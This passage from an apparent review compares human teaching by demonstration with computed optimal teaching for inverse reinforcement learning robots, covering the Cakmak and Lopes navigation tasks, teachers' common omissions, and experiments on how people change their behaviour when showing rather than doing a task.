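The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys at most one bit on average. After an average unguided demonstration, the learner would therefore need about ten perfectly chosen questions in Task 2, and about one in Task 1, to catch up with a learner that had seen the optimal demonstration.

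The table's figures are calculated from group means. Every teacher in a task faces the same optimum, so the ratio is also the average of the individual ratios, but this is not true of bits. For example, if one teacher leaves 0.1 of the volume and another leaves 0.9, they convey 3.3 and 0.2 bits, or 1.7 on average, but their mean volume of 0.5 corresponds to only one bit. The average teacher's shortfall in bits is therefore at most the figure in the table, and it is smaller where teachers differed widely, as in Task 1.

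### Why Task 2 is the extreme case

Task 2 has the largest shortfall on all three scales, partly because its optimal demonstrations convey the most information. Its target weights make dark ground about ten times as bad as light ground. Few candidates have such a large ratio, so a demonstration that proves it rules out nearly all of them, as in the two-road example. A teacher who conveyed nothing would fall 10.7 bits short in Task 2 but only 2.6 bits short in Task 1.

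People conveyed the smallest share of the available information in Task 2, about 8 percent of the possible bits, compared with 59 percent in Task 1, 44 percent in Task 3 and 26 percent in Task 4. Task 2 allowed only one demonstration, and nearly all the information lay at the junction of the dark path and the light path, so a teacher whose path missed the junction had no second attempt. Every path people submitted performed the task flawlessly, but on average a demonstration eliminated less than half of the candidates.

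The ratio of 900 is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the optimum of 0.0006 is a sampled estimate. If the program drew 10,000 samples, chance could easily have left four or eight instead of six. The ratio would then be anywhere from about 700 to 1,350. The shortfall in bits would change by only about half a bit either way, which is a good reason to prefer bits for this task.

### Volume and the learner's behaviour

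Cakmak and Lopes used the remaining volume to measure the performance of a learner trained on people's demonstrations. They report how often an IRL agent chose the right action in their simulations, but not after training on those demonstrations, so we don't know how the robot would have behaved after an average human lesson.

In the two-road example, a teacher who starts where both roads are equally long leaves 50 percent of the candidates, not far from the average in Task 2. If the learner picks one of these at random, then at *r* = 5 it will take the dark road four times out of five, at twice the cost of the detour. After the demonstration at *r* = 9, it would never make that mistake.

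The simulations on the actual maps suggest milder effects. The graph of correct actions covers both random and optimal teaching from the first demonstration on, and its scale is marked only from 80 to 100 percent. A learner that has seen one random demonstration therefore seems to get roughly 80 percent or more of its actions right. It may still fail in the squares where the trade-off matters, because those squares have little weight in an average over all squares.

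In the threshold experiment in Cakmak's thesis, again a classification task, only two of 20 people gave the optimal pair of examples, but the learners still reached an average accuracy of 98 percent. The teachers used 5.4 examples on average instead of two. When people can give as many examples as they like, they can make up for much of a poor choice of examples by giving more. Tasks 1 and 2 did not allow this.

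Cakmak and Lopes do not report how many demonstrations people gave in Tasks 3 and 4, where the optimal sets contain two each. If people gave one, part of their shortfall comes from stopping early, and if they gave four, the comparison understates their shortfall. The prize for the best learner with the fewest examples probably encouraged them to stop early, and Cakmak and Lopes mention too few demonstrations among the mistakes in both tasks.

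A new version of the study could measure both volume and behaviour, as Larian and colleagues did for feedback chosen by a program.

### Whether people did better than chance

A score between perfect and useless is hard to interpret without knowing what a random click would score, and the results don't include a random teacher. The simulations compared random start squares only with the algorithm. They found that it takes about 16 random demonstrations to match the optimal set, but that doesn't show how people compare with random choice.

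For Tasks 1 and 2, the right baseline would be the average volume after one random start. Cakmak and Lopes plot this as the first point of a curve but do not print its value or mark the human scores on the same graph. The human means of 0.34 and 0.54 fall within the graph's marked volume range of 0.2 to 0.8, so they could be on either side of the random average. For Tasks 3 and 4, the baseline would also depend on how many demonstrations each person gave.

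The counts of optimal teachers give indirect but fairly good evidence that people beat chance in Task 1, depending on the map. If the map has 50 open squares and exactly one is best, the chance that three or more of ten random clickers would pick it is less than one in 1,000, so at least some of the successful teachers must have reasoned their way there. But if five squares were tied for best, the chance would be 7 percent. The teachers' answers about strategy also support the conclusion that they beat chance.

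That argument doesn't work for Tasks 2 and 4, because a group of ten people clicking at random would often include no optimal teacher either. The average person in Task 2 might have done better or worse than random clicking. Someone with a mistaken idea of what is informative could do worse by avoiding good squares more consistently than chance would.

This would be easy to settle for Tasks 1 and 2. A program could generate the path from every square on the map and average the remaining volumes, with no new participants.

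### Later studies

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison, in which untrained people and an algorithm chose demonstrations for the same IRL learner and were scored on the same measure. The main figures on how far natural teaching falls short of the optimum in such tasks therefore still come from 40 people on two small maps.

Some later studies have a computed optimum but give the teacher a different task. In Aoyama and Howard's pendulum study, participants chose states to teach a motor skill rather than a reward. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) compared 20 novices with a computed ideal, but the novices taught by giving rewards. The program picked eight situations and actions at random, and the novice graded each one with a slider. This design measures how accurately people grade but not how well they choose situations, and the choice of situations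 caused the whole shortfall in Tasks 1 and 2.

Other studies let people choose teaching examples but have no optimal set to compare them with. Ho and colleagues compared people's demonstrations with the predictions of a Bayesian model of teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares demonstrations that people gave without guidance with ones the robot asked for, based on how well a robot arm recovered the intended reward. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) describes experiments with student volunteers as teachers, but it is mainly about how much faster a learner improves if it assumes that its teacher is choosing helpful examples.

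The closest match to the navigation tasks is *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), in which 18 people chose start positions for a navigation task and then explained their choices. Nine tried to spread the positions evenly over the map, two chose at random, and three switched from an even spread to random positions. The remaining four looked for "critical" positions with several equally good paths to the goal, which are break-even states. Those four make up 22 percent of the group, which is not directly comparable to the 12.5 percent who gave optimal sets in 2012, because the 18 people were describing their intentions, and choosing a good kind of start is easier than finding the best one.

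## Which informative situations teachers leave out

Untrained teachers usually have a reason for the start state they choose, but they seldom weigh trade-offs. Cakmak and Lopes name four common mistakes in the navigation tasks. People assumed that the longest path would teach the most, started very close to the goal, tried to include obstacles in the path, or gave too few demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes list these mistakes to explain why even teachers who had received advice fell short of the optimum, but they don't give counts. Teachers without advice probably made the same mistakes at least as often, since the advice was meant to prevent them.

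### Four mistakes in the navigation tasks

The table pairs each mistake with an example from the two-road map, where the true cost of a dark square is ten times that of a light one. On that map, the best single demonstration rules out all but 5.6 percent of the candidate costs, and the best pair rules out all but 1.0 percent.

| Mistake | Tasks | What goes missing | Example with two roads | Volume left |
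|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting very close to the goal | 1, 2 | Break-even state | 1 dark square, or a detour of 30 light ones | 98.3% |
| Choosing the longest path | 2, 4 | Break-even state | 20 dark squares, or a detour of 40 light ones | 25% |
| Including obstacles for their own sake | 4 | Break-even state | A wall leaves only one sensible route | 100% |
| Stopping too early | 3, 4 | Coverage of both sides of the trade-off | Only the start with *r* = 9 | 5.6% |

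Near the goal there is usually only one reasonable way to finish. In the first example, the teacher crosses the single dark square, and the learner can conclude only that the penalty for a dark square is at most 30 times the penalty for a light one, which was already true of nearly every candidate.

The longest path is a better guess, and in Task 1 it is nearly right, because the program chose the farthest square from which both ways round are equally long. Extra steps at the start of a path also never remove information. The rule fails when the longest path does not pass through the break-even state. In the table's example, the teacher walks 40 squares to show that dark ground costs at least twice as much as light ground. Starting where the choice is between 2 dark squares and 18 light ones would show that it costs at least nine times as much, with less than half the walking. In Task 2,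 three of the advised teachers started in the bottom left corner of the map, away from the best square. Cakmak and Lopes still count their paths as relatively informative because they ran through the junction of the light and dark roads.

Showing a robot how to get around an obstacle is natural but unnecessary in these tasks, because the learner already has the map and can work out a way around by itself. If there is only one way around a wall, the teacher takes it whatever the reward weights are. A wall helps only if it creates two routes and the choice between them depends on the preference being taught. Cakmak and Lopes illustrate this with a teacher who wants to convey a preference for green areas. From one start, the teacher can choose between the green road and a real alternative. From another there is no choice, and from a third the two roads differ only in length, so a demonstration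 there reveals nothing about green.

Teachers can fail at coverage by stopping too early, even after a perfect first demonstration. In Task 3, a single path to the star doesn't show whether the agent is avoiding the diamond. In the two-road example, a teacher who stops after *r* = 9 leaves out 2.5 of the 6.6 bits that the pair conveys. In both cases, the missing demonstration starts near the same break-even state as the first, but on the other side of it.

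### Three failures defined as sets

On real robots the reward weights are rarely available, so researchers need another way to define a bad set of demonstrations. Sena and Howard use three sets. *B* contains every performance of the task that the robot should be capable of, *D* contains the demonstrations the teacher has given, and *R* contains everything the robot can do after learning from them. If the task is to remove any of 100 plants from a tray, *B* has 100 members, one for each plant.

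- A demonstration is incorrect if it belongs to *D* but not to *B*, because it is not an example of the task. In their plant-sorting study, this happened when people picked up a different plant from the one they had announced.
- Undemonstrated states are the members of *B* that belong to neither *R* nor *D*. The teacher hasn't shown them and the robot can't work them out from the rest.
- An ambiguous demonstration adds little or nothing, typically because its distance from the earlier ones is below some threshold.

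These failures lower teaching efficiency in different ways. Suppose five demonstrations enable the robot to pick 40 of the 100 plants, an efficiency of 8 percent per demonstration. If the sixth is an ambiguous demonstration next to the others, the robot still picks 40 and the efficiency falls to 6.7 percent. If the teacher instead gives the sixth in a corner that has no demonstrations yet, and the robot can then pick 60, the efficiency rises to 10 percent. An incorrect demonstration can reduce the number of plants the robot picks.

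Sena and Howard attribute the last two failures to teachers' beliefs about the robot. Teachers leave states undemonstrated because they overestimate what the robot can do, and they give ambiguous demonstrations because they underestimate how much it learns from each one. Their framework models these beliefs as a combination of what the teacher expected beforehand and what the teacher has seen the robot do.

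This account is helpful, but a teacher can overestimate and underestimate the robot at the same time. Someone who gives several demonstrations at the top of the tray and none at the bottom believes that the robot needs repetition in one place and no examples in another. This teacher seems to misjudge how far a demonstration generalises, rather than how good the robot is overall. Sena and Howard's examples include a set bunched at the top of the tray and another that leaves part of the tray uncovered.

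Distance is also a poor guide to ambiguity for an IRL learner. After a demonstration from *r* = 9, one from *r* = 5 adds nothing, even if it takes place on the opposite side of the map. The starts with *r* = 9 and *r* = 11 might be neighbouring squares, yet each adds information. Sena and Howard also offer a test for ambiguity that avoids this problem, which is whether the share of the task the robot has learned stays about the same after the demonstration. However, their sign of an incorrect demonstration is that this share fails to rise, so a demonstration that changes nothing meets both criteria. Someone has to look at the demonstration to tell which failure it is, as Sena and Howard did for incorrect demonstrations.

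Incorrect demonstrations do the most damage to an IRL learner that trusts its teacher completely. If a teacher at *r* = 9 takes the dark road by mistake, the learner concludes that the cost ratio is at most 9 and permanently discards the true value of 10. This error cannot be detected from the remaining volume, because 94.4 percent looks like the result of a harmless, uninformative demonstration.

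Researchers can study this failure separately by telling teachers what to demonstrate. In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022) had 27 people guide a robot's arm to the same 18 buttons on two faces of a box, three times each in a session. The robot's success on those buttons correlated strongly (0.85) with its success on new targets. Some people gave good demonstrations from the first day, and others only in a second session on another day. Omissions can't explain these differences, since everyone demonstrated the same targets.

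### Where people place demonstrations on robots

In most robot tasks people also decide how often to repeat each situation, and their choices tend to be unbalanced. In *Shaping Imbalance into Balance*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this while people were still giving demonstrations. They treated data collection as a decision process in which the robot chooses actions that bring the demonstrations it receives closer to a target distribution. Robots trained on these demonstrations generalised significantly better than robots trained on demonstrations given without this guidance.

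In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), the robot stayed where it was between demonstrations in the natural condition and moved to a new position in the active condition. People in the active condition saw their demonstrations as more diverse and also thought diversity more important. The natural condition doesn't measure people's ideas about teaching alone, because a robot that stays in place makes it easy to repeat the same situation. Still, the better result in the active condition shows that people in the natural condition had left out situations the robot needed.

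Unbalanced demonstrations are especially harmful to a learner that copies actions because standard imitation learning gives every recorded state and action the same weight, as *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) explains. Suppose such a learner can't tell two situations apart and must choose one steering angle for both. If nine demonstrations show 0 degrees and one shows 10, the angle with the smallest average squared error is 1 degree, which is nearly right in the common situation but 9 degrees off in the rare one. An IRL learner that turns each choice into an inequality is unaffected by repeated demonstrations, so it is harmed only if the rare situation is missing altogether.

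According to the analysis in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, the best balance of demonstrations depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn and how accurately the robot must learn it, so some situations may need more demonstrations than others. Hou (2025), in *Active Robot Learning from Demonstrations for Sub-Optimal Human Teaching*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which may need more demonstrations of meeting an oncoming vehicle than of driving straight on an empty road, even though driving on an empty road is far more common. Hou adds that situations people consider easy can be hard for the learner, and vice versa.

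Break-even states are rare in the same way. Half of the 18 people in the 2024 navigation study described earlier tried to spread their start positions evenly over the map. Even spacing avoids clusters, but it resembles random choice, which did far worse than the computed sets in Cakmak and Lopes's simulations.

### What people leave out of tasks with many steps

In longer tasks, teachers also choose where one demonstration should end and the next begin. Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues asked in *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration* whether people without training in robotics make this choice well. Moorman, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe the experiments in full in *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*. In the first experiment, 28 mostly young people recruited through university mailing lists taught a robot arm to mix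 soil for plants. A recipe might call for two scoops of sand and one of manure. Participants moved the arm by hand and could save a stretch of movement under a name in an interface and reuse it.

A teacher could record the whole recipe as one movement, record one movement for each scoop from pot to bowl, or record picking up the sand and pouring it out separately. The choice matters because the robot combines the recorded movements to carry out new recipes. Moorman and colleagues tested five people's demonstrations on the robot with ten recipes, seven of them new.

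| What the teacher recorded | Recipes the robot could make |
|---|---|
| The whole recipe as one movement | 3 of 10 |
| Each scoop from pot to bowl | 7 of 10 |
| Picking up and pouring separately | 10 of 10 |

With one long movement, the robot could make only the three recipes it had seen. With one movement per scoop, it could make any number of scoops but failed when the pots had moved, because it dipped the scoop where the sand used to be and poured nothing into the bowl. A continuous movement from pot to bowl fits two goals equally well, going to a certain spot on the table and going to the sand wherever it is. Separating the two parts of the movement makes "sand in the scoop" a separate goal, so the robot can look for a way to reach it.

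Only 10 of the 28 people divided the task into separate movements in the first round. The experimenters then gave them tasks with a lot of repetition (ten scoops of sand and three of lime) or with a different recipe each time, and the two kinds of task were similarly effective at encouraging people to divide them. After people read instructions with an example about cooking eggs and a note that the robot could not touch two objects in one movement, 24 divided the task. Most commonly they made each scoop one movement, and only 7 of the 28 separated picking up from pouring.

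These omissions differ from those in the navigation tasks because everyone showed every ingredient and step. The robot lacked information about which parts of a movement belong together and which could change independently. Moorman and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to divide a continuous arm movement into sub-tasks because it has no natural sign of where one ends.

### Clear cases first: a comparison from classification

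In classification, people leave out examples near the boundary between categories more systematically. In Khan and colleagues' study, 31 participants first arranged photographs of the objects along a ruler by how easy the objects were to pick up. Twenty then began the robot's lesson with the object they had rated easiest, six with the hardest and five with something else. When the experimenters asked why they hadn't started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

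Khan and colleagues used a simple rule to sort the sequences into three groups. Fourteen switched between the two kinds of object, most of them starting at the extremes and working inwards. Another 14 ran along the ruler from one end towards the other, and three contained only objects that could be picked up. Teachers who begin with clear cases therefore often move towards the boundary, but they use several examples on the way.

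Khan and colleagues show that this can be sensible if the learner resembles a person. A person looking at a toothbrush notices many features, such as its colour, weight and length, and has to work out which matters. Suppose each object has several features with values between 0 and 1, and its label depends only on whether one particular feature is at least ½. The learner knows that a single feature decides the label but not which one, and picks at random among the rules that fit the examples. The teacher shows one positive and one negative object. Let *g* be the gap between the two objects on the feature that matters, with ½ at its midpoint, and let *c* be the sum of their gaps on the other features.

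Rules that use the right feature put the threshold somewhere in the gap, so they mislabel a share *g*/4 of new objects on average. Rules that use a wrong feature mislabel half. Because the learner picks a rule of the right kind with probability *g*/(*g* + *c*), its expected error is

(*g*²/4 + *c*/2) / (*g* + *c*).

If there are no other features, *c* is 0 and the error is *g*/4. Two objects right beside the boundary then teach the rule perfectly, while two extreme objects leave an error of 25 percent. With three irrelevant features, *c* averages 1, because two random values differ by a third on average. If *c* is 1, the pair at the boundary leaves an error of 50 percent, as bad as guessing, because the objects differ only in the irrelevant features. The extreme pair leaves 37.5 percent, and the best pair, with a gap of 0.73, leaves 36.6 percent. As irrelevant features are added, the best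 opening pair moves closer to the two extremes.

People who teach this way may be solving a different problem from the algorithm's. The optimal set for the threshold task assumes that the learner already knows which feature matters. Cakmak and Lopes's learner similarly starts with a list of the features and lacks only their weights.

### Three explanations tested against the mistakes

The first possible cause is that people picture the robot as a human pupil. Besides the calculation above, one detail of Khan and colleagues' study supports this. The experimenters let 16 people speak freely and restricted 15 others to saying "graspable" or "not graspable". All three people who showed only positive examples were in the first group, and they told the robot why the objects were easy to pick up. Khan and colleagues speculate that these three felt they had already described the rule. With such small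 groups, chance alone would put all three among the free speakers about one time in eight.

If teachers picture the learner as human-like, that would also explain their interest in obstacles and why some start close to the goal. A pupil who has never seen the map may need to learn how to get round a wall, and an easy example is a good first lesson. Cakmak and Lopes report starts very close to the goal only in Tasks 1 and 2, which allowed a single demonstration, so a teacher who planned to begin with an easy case and work up to harder ones would have shown only the easy one. This explanation fits the evidence, but neither study tested it. Researchers could test it by telling some teachers exactly which features the robot considers and seeing whether they start nearer the break-even state.

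Another possible cause is that teachers can't see what the robot has learned. That is a good explanation for why they stop too early and repeat demonstrations needlessly. Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots and found that demonstrations tend to be redundant and overly cautious when the robot learns only after the teaching is over. Only four of the studies support this finding, and they did not intend their review to be systematic. In some of the other studies, the robot learned nothing and only moved its gaze or gave scripted responses, yet people still adjusted their demonstrations as if it were learning. Teachers evidently use whatever signs they get. Sena and Howard's own experiments, in which some people received feedback on the robot's progress, also support this explanation.

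It can't explain the misses in Tasks 1 and 2, where people chose their only demonstration before the robot had learned anything. In the 2023 study by Hou and colleagues, moving the robot to new places was enough to make people value diversity more. A view of the learner didn't cause that change, because the robot learned after the session in both conditions.

Effort is the weakest of the three explanations for the choice of start state. In the navigation tasks, clicking on a good square took no more work than clicking on a bad one, although finding a good one took some thought and the pay was low. Effort might explain why some teachers in Tasks 3 and 4 stopped early, but the instructions also asked them to use few examples. Khan and colleagues gave their participants a similar instruction, but they used well over the two examples they needed.

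In tasks with many steps, leaving out useful sub-tasks doesn't seem to save teachers work. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues had 28 people teach a robot several household tasks. Those who recorded fewer sub-tasks reported a higher workload, perhaps because each recording was longer. People with more experience of teaching other people also recorded fewer sub-tasks, but their demonstrations were not measurably better or worse. None of the participants saw the robot carry out what it had learned, which the researchers think may have reduced their motivation to improve. Their teaching still improved over the session, in which they watched videos of an expert dividing up each task they had just taught.

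## How people change their behaviour when asked to show a task

A teacher can fall far short of the optimal teaching set and still do better than someone who isn't trying to teach. Researchers can measure this difference by giving two groups the same task and telling only one of them that somebody will learn by watching. When Ho and colleagues did this, the people who were told took longer routes, stepped on squares they could have avoided and sometimes went back and forth over the same ones. In theory, a helpful teacher should sometimes be inefficient in this way.

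### Why a helpful teacher departs from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that the demonstrator performs the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is not always the best way to teach. They model teaching as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the preferences that determine it. A demonstration that earns slightly less reward can increase the total if it helps the robot act better afterwards.

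In one example, a human makes two office supplies, either two of one kind or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better, so an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert learns only that θ is below 0.5. It estimates θ as the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9.

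If the human makes one of each instead, the demonstration is worth 1.00. The robot infers that the two kinds are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The human loses 0.02 on the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes, even though the robot's inference is slightly wrong.

Making one of each gives 51 in total whatever θ is, while making two staples gives 92 × (1 − θ). A helpful human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

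Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teaching on a grid in which some areas were more rewarding than others. In their example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of reward weights, the robot earned more reward and estimated the weights more accurately after instructive demonstrations. A program generated all the demonstrations, so the simulations show what a good teacher would do, but experiments with people are needed to show whether they teach this way.

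### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues describe teaching with three linked probabilities. They start with a person who is simply doing the task under some reward *R*. The probability that this person takes action *a* in state *s* is

*D*(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*) / λ),

where *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the value of the action and ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total over all actions gives the probability. The number λ sets how often the person errs. Near zero, the person always takes the best action, and when λ is very large the choice is almost random. The probability of a whole path *j*, written *D*(*j* | *R*), is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

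An observer who sees the path can work backwards to the reward. If all rewards were equally likely beforehand, the observer's belief in *R* is

*O*(*R* | *j*) ∝ *D*(*j* | *R*).

This is Bayesian IRL, the method that treats each choice as evidence of limited strength. A person who is showing the task anticipates this inference and favours paths that lead the observer to the right reward:

*S*(*j* | *R*) ∝ *O*(*R* | *j*)^α.

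The exponent α sets how strongly the person favours the most informative paths. The person chooses a path at random when α is zero and becomes more likely to choose the most informative one as α grows.

The idea comes from models of teaching by example. A teacher who draws three even numbers at random from a fixed list, with repeats allowed, is as likely to draw (2, 2, 2) as (2, 18, 202). The second draw is a much better lesson, because a learner who sees 2 three times may conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

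### A grid with two goals

Ho and colleagues prove that the model favours some paths to the correct goal over others. Their proof uses a small grid with two possible goals, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the grid has two rows and three columns, and the person starts in the middle of the bottom row. Goal X is in the top left corner, goal Y is in the top right, and only one of them holds the reward. The two shortest paths to X are left then up, and up then left.

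Suppose a person who is just doing the task makes a wrong move one time in ten. The first move towards X can be left or up. Both are equally good, so each has a probability of 0.45, and the wrong move, to the right, has a probability of 0.1. The second move is correct with a probability of 0.9.

| Path | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X afterwards |
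|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 97.6% |
| Up, then left | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 90.0% |

Going up first is also a sensible way to start towards Y, so a person heading for Y would need only one mistake to end up at X by going up and then left. They would need two mistakes to get there by going left and then up. Someone doing the task has no reason to prefer either path to X, but someone showing it has a reason to go left first. If only the four two-move paths that end at a goal are possible, a teacher with α = 1 goes left and then up 49 percent of the time, and up and then left 45 percent of the time. With α = 10, the figures are 69 and 31 percent.

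With α = 1, the teacher also walks to the wrong goal in the remaining 6 percent of cases. The formula for showing has no term for the reward the teacher collects, which is a weakness of this first version of the model.

Going left first helps only if the observer allows for mistakes. If the observer assumed that the person never errs, reaching X by either path would prove that X is the goal. The learner in Cakmak and Lopes's study makes that assumption, so it would gain nothing from this kind of signalling.

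The model also predicts loops. If extra steps carry no penalty, a teacher can go back to a square and repeat an informative move, provided the way back does not suggest a different goal.

### Two experiments with people

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 59. They told all participants where the reward was. People in the "Do" group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. In the "Show" group, the bonus depended on how well a partner who did not know the reward's location performed after watching their moves. There were nine rounds, three for each goal.

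In the model, entering % or & from one particular side signals the goal more clearly. A route to & that goes right first, for example, contains more moves that would also suit someone heading for #. The Show group entered from the clearer side in 61 percent of rounds (an average of 1.82 out of 3), compared with 35 percent (1.05 out of 3) for the Do group. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The Show group missed the clearer path in about four rounds out of ten, even though it was no longer than the other path.

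For #, people in the Show group swerved, changing direction more than once, in 0.83 of 3 rounds on average, compared with 0.26 in the Do group. The model predicts no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that people in the Show group were trying to look as if they were moving "directly" towards the goal.

In the second experiment, the teacher had to convey which colours were dangerous, information the learner could use on another map. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot that does not know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person with no particular preference is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement. After seeing one walk on the pavement, the robot should estimate a two-thirds chance that grass is forbidden. A person who wants to show that grass is allowed walks on it every time.

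Ho and colleagues used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points per visit, giving eight possible combinations. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow goal earned ten points. The experimenters told all participants which colours were safe. They also told the Show group that another person would watch and then apply the lesson on a different grid, and that this partner's points would count towards the teacher's bonus. After two exclusions, 29 people remained in each group.

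| Measure | Do group | Show group |
|---|---|---|
| How evenly people spread their visits over the three colours (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, once the person had reached one | 82% | 87% |
| Average number of returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences are statistically reliable, but the first two are modest. The increase in returns is by far the largest. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, nearly as large as the mean, so some teachers looped often and others hardly at all.

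Extra steps and safe tiles carried no penalty, so these teachers could show the task and lose almost no points. The two groups won about the same number.

Ho and colleagues then fed the paths to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which finds the reward weights that make the observed path most probable. It considers a continuous range of weights instead of the eight rewards in the model, and it does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching. It still recovered weights closer to the true ones from the Show group than from the Do group, even though the Show group's demonstrations were meant for a human partner. The paper reports this comparison only as a graph, without a statistical test, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

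### Objections and later experiments

Several of the six NeurIPS reviewers of Ho and colleagues' paper were not convinced that the teaching model explained the behaviour. One pointed out that people who are showing a task may just act more randomly, which would also spread their visits over more colours. The reviewer suggested comparing the teaching model with a noisier model of doing the task. The published version makes this comparison by fitting the noise level separately for each group, and the teaching model still describes the Show group better.

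That answer is only partly satisfying, because the teaching model has four adjustable numbers and the model of doing has one. More flexible models tend to fit better whether or not they are right. But the teaching model fit the Do group worse than the model of doing did, which we would not expect from flexibility alone.

A second reviewer thought the comparison between people and the model was too loose, partly because a figure showed only the model's two most probable paths to each goal. If the goal is two squares up and two across, there are six shortest paths, and four of them go through the middle. The reviewer guessed that these four are together more probable than the two along the edges. But if a person chooses evenly between equally good moves, each group has a total probability of one half. By leaving out the other paths, the figure made the model's predictions look more definite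 than they were.

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether observers learn more from people who were asked to show a task. The researchers showed each of the 464 demonstrations from the colour-task experiment to new people, who had to say which colours were safe. Demonstrations from the Show group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5. An observer who would otherwise have been right 75 percent of the time would be right about 82 percent of the time.

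The 2018 paper also repairs the model by giving the teacher two aims. At every step, the teacher's reward is the ordinary reward of the task plus κ times the increase in the observer's belief in the true reward, where κ is how much the teacher cares about teaching. The teacher will step on a dangerous tile only if what the observer learns outweighs the lost points. It also plans one step at a time, based on what the observer believes so far, so the model can account for long repetitive paths.

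Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, fitted a model of this kind to each of the same 58 people separately, using a test that accounts for the extra parameters. Adding a wish to teach improved the fit to the Show group far more than chance could explain, but improved the fit to the Do group no more than chance often would. This is the best available evidence against the suggestion that showing is just noise.

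They also ran a new experiment in which showing could lose a player points. Players lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Stepping off a green "jumper" tile sometimes carried the player two squares instead of one, which took them over a red tile. This happened three times in four for strong jumpers and once in four for weak ones. All 80 participants knew which kind of jumper they had, and the 41 in the Show group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind it was by watching.

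The Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round, and the odds that a jump risked landing on red were more than twice as high. A strong jumper who tries to clear a single red tile loses 2.5 points on average, because the jump fails one time in four. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so the jump makes up for this loss if it raises the partner's chance of being right by 2.5 percentage points.

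The risky jumps also suggest that teachers expect observers to consider why someone would take the risk. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher whose observer learns only from how often jumps succeed. This teacher jumps more but has no reason to take extra risks, because safe jumps provide the same statistics. Taking a risk makes sense if the observer will think that nobody would try it with weak jumpers. Among 320 new observers, the Show group's demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Because observers were learning how the tiles work rather than what the reward is, the result supports the general account of showing more than it supports any claim about IRL.

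Not everyone who is asked to show a task does so, however. Milli and Dragan reanalysed the colour experiment and found that the model of doing fit better than the teaching model for 89.7 percent of the Do group, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0 percent of the Show group. They also described each person's moves as a mixture of the two models. The best single mixture for the whole Show group was half and half, but the best mixtures for individuals varied widely and tended to fall into two clusters.

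Some people may not have tried, and others may have tried in a way that the model does not describe. Reasoning about what a learner knows takes effort, and *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* notes that teachers can use less demanding rules of thumb instead. One such rule, "step on every safe colour", works well on the coloured grid, but no rule that simple finds a break-even state.

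### Why the same kind of people score poorly against the optimum

The results above don't necessarily contradict Cakmak and Lopes's finding that only five of 40 unguided teachers gave an optimal set, because the two studies used different baselines. Ho and colleagues compared people who were showing a task with people who were just doing it, while Cakmak and Lopes compared people's teaching with the best teaching possible. A teacher may convey twice as much as someone merely doing the task and still convey a small share of what the optimal set would. Neither study shows how its teachers would compare with the other's baseline, because Ho and colleagues computed no optimal set and Cakmak and Lopes had no group that simply did the task.

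Teachers also controlled different things in the two kinds of task. On the coloured grid, everyone started in the same square and chose every move. In the navigation tasks, people chose only the start square on a map, so they could not use the detours, loops and risky jumps that people used to teach when they were free to move. Some people who taught badly in the navigation tasks might have taught well if they had been able to choose the moves.

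The tasks also differed in what the teacher had to convey. On the coloured grid, the teacher had to show which colours were safe, and could do so directly by visiting a safe tile. In Task 2 of the navigation study, the teacher had to convey a ten-to-one trade-off. People may be good at signalling yes-or-no facts but poor at signalling trade-offs. That would fit their failures on the uneven trade-offs in the navigation tasks, but no experiment has varied the kind of lesson while keeping everything else the same.

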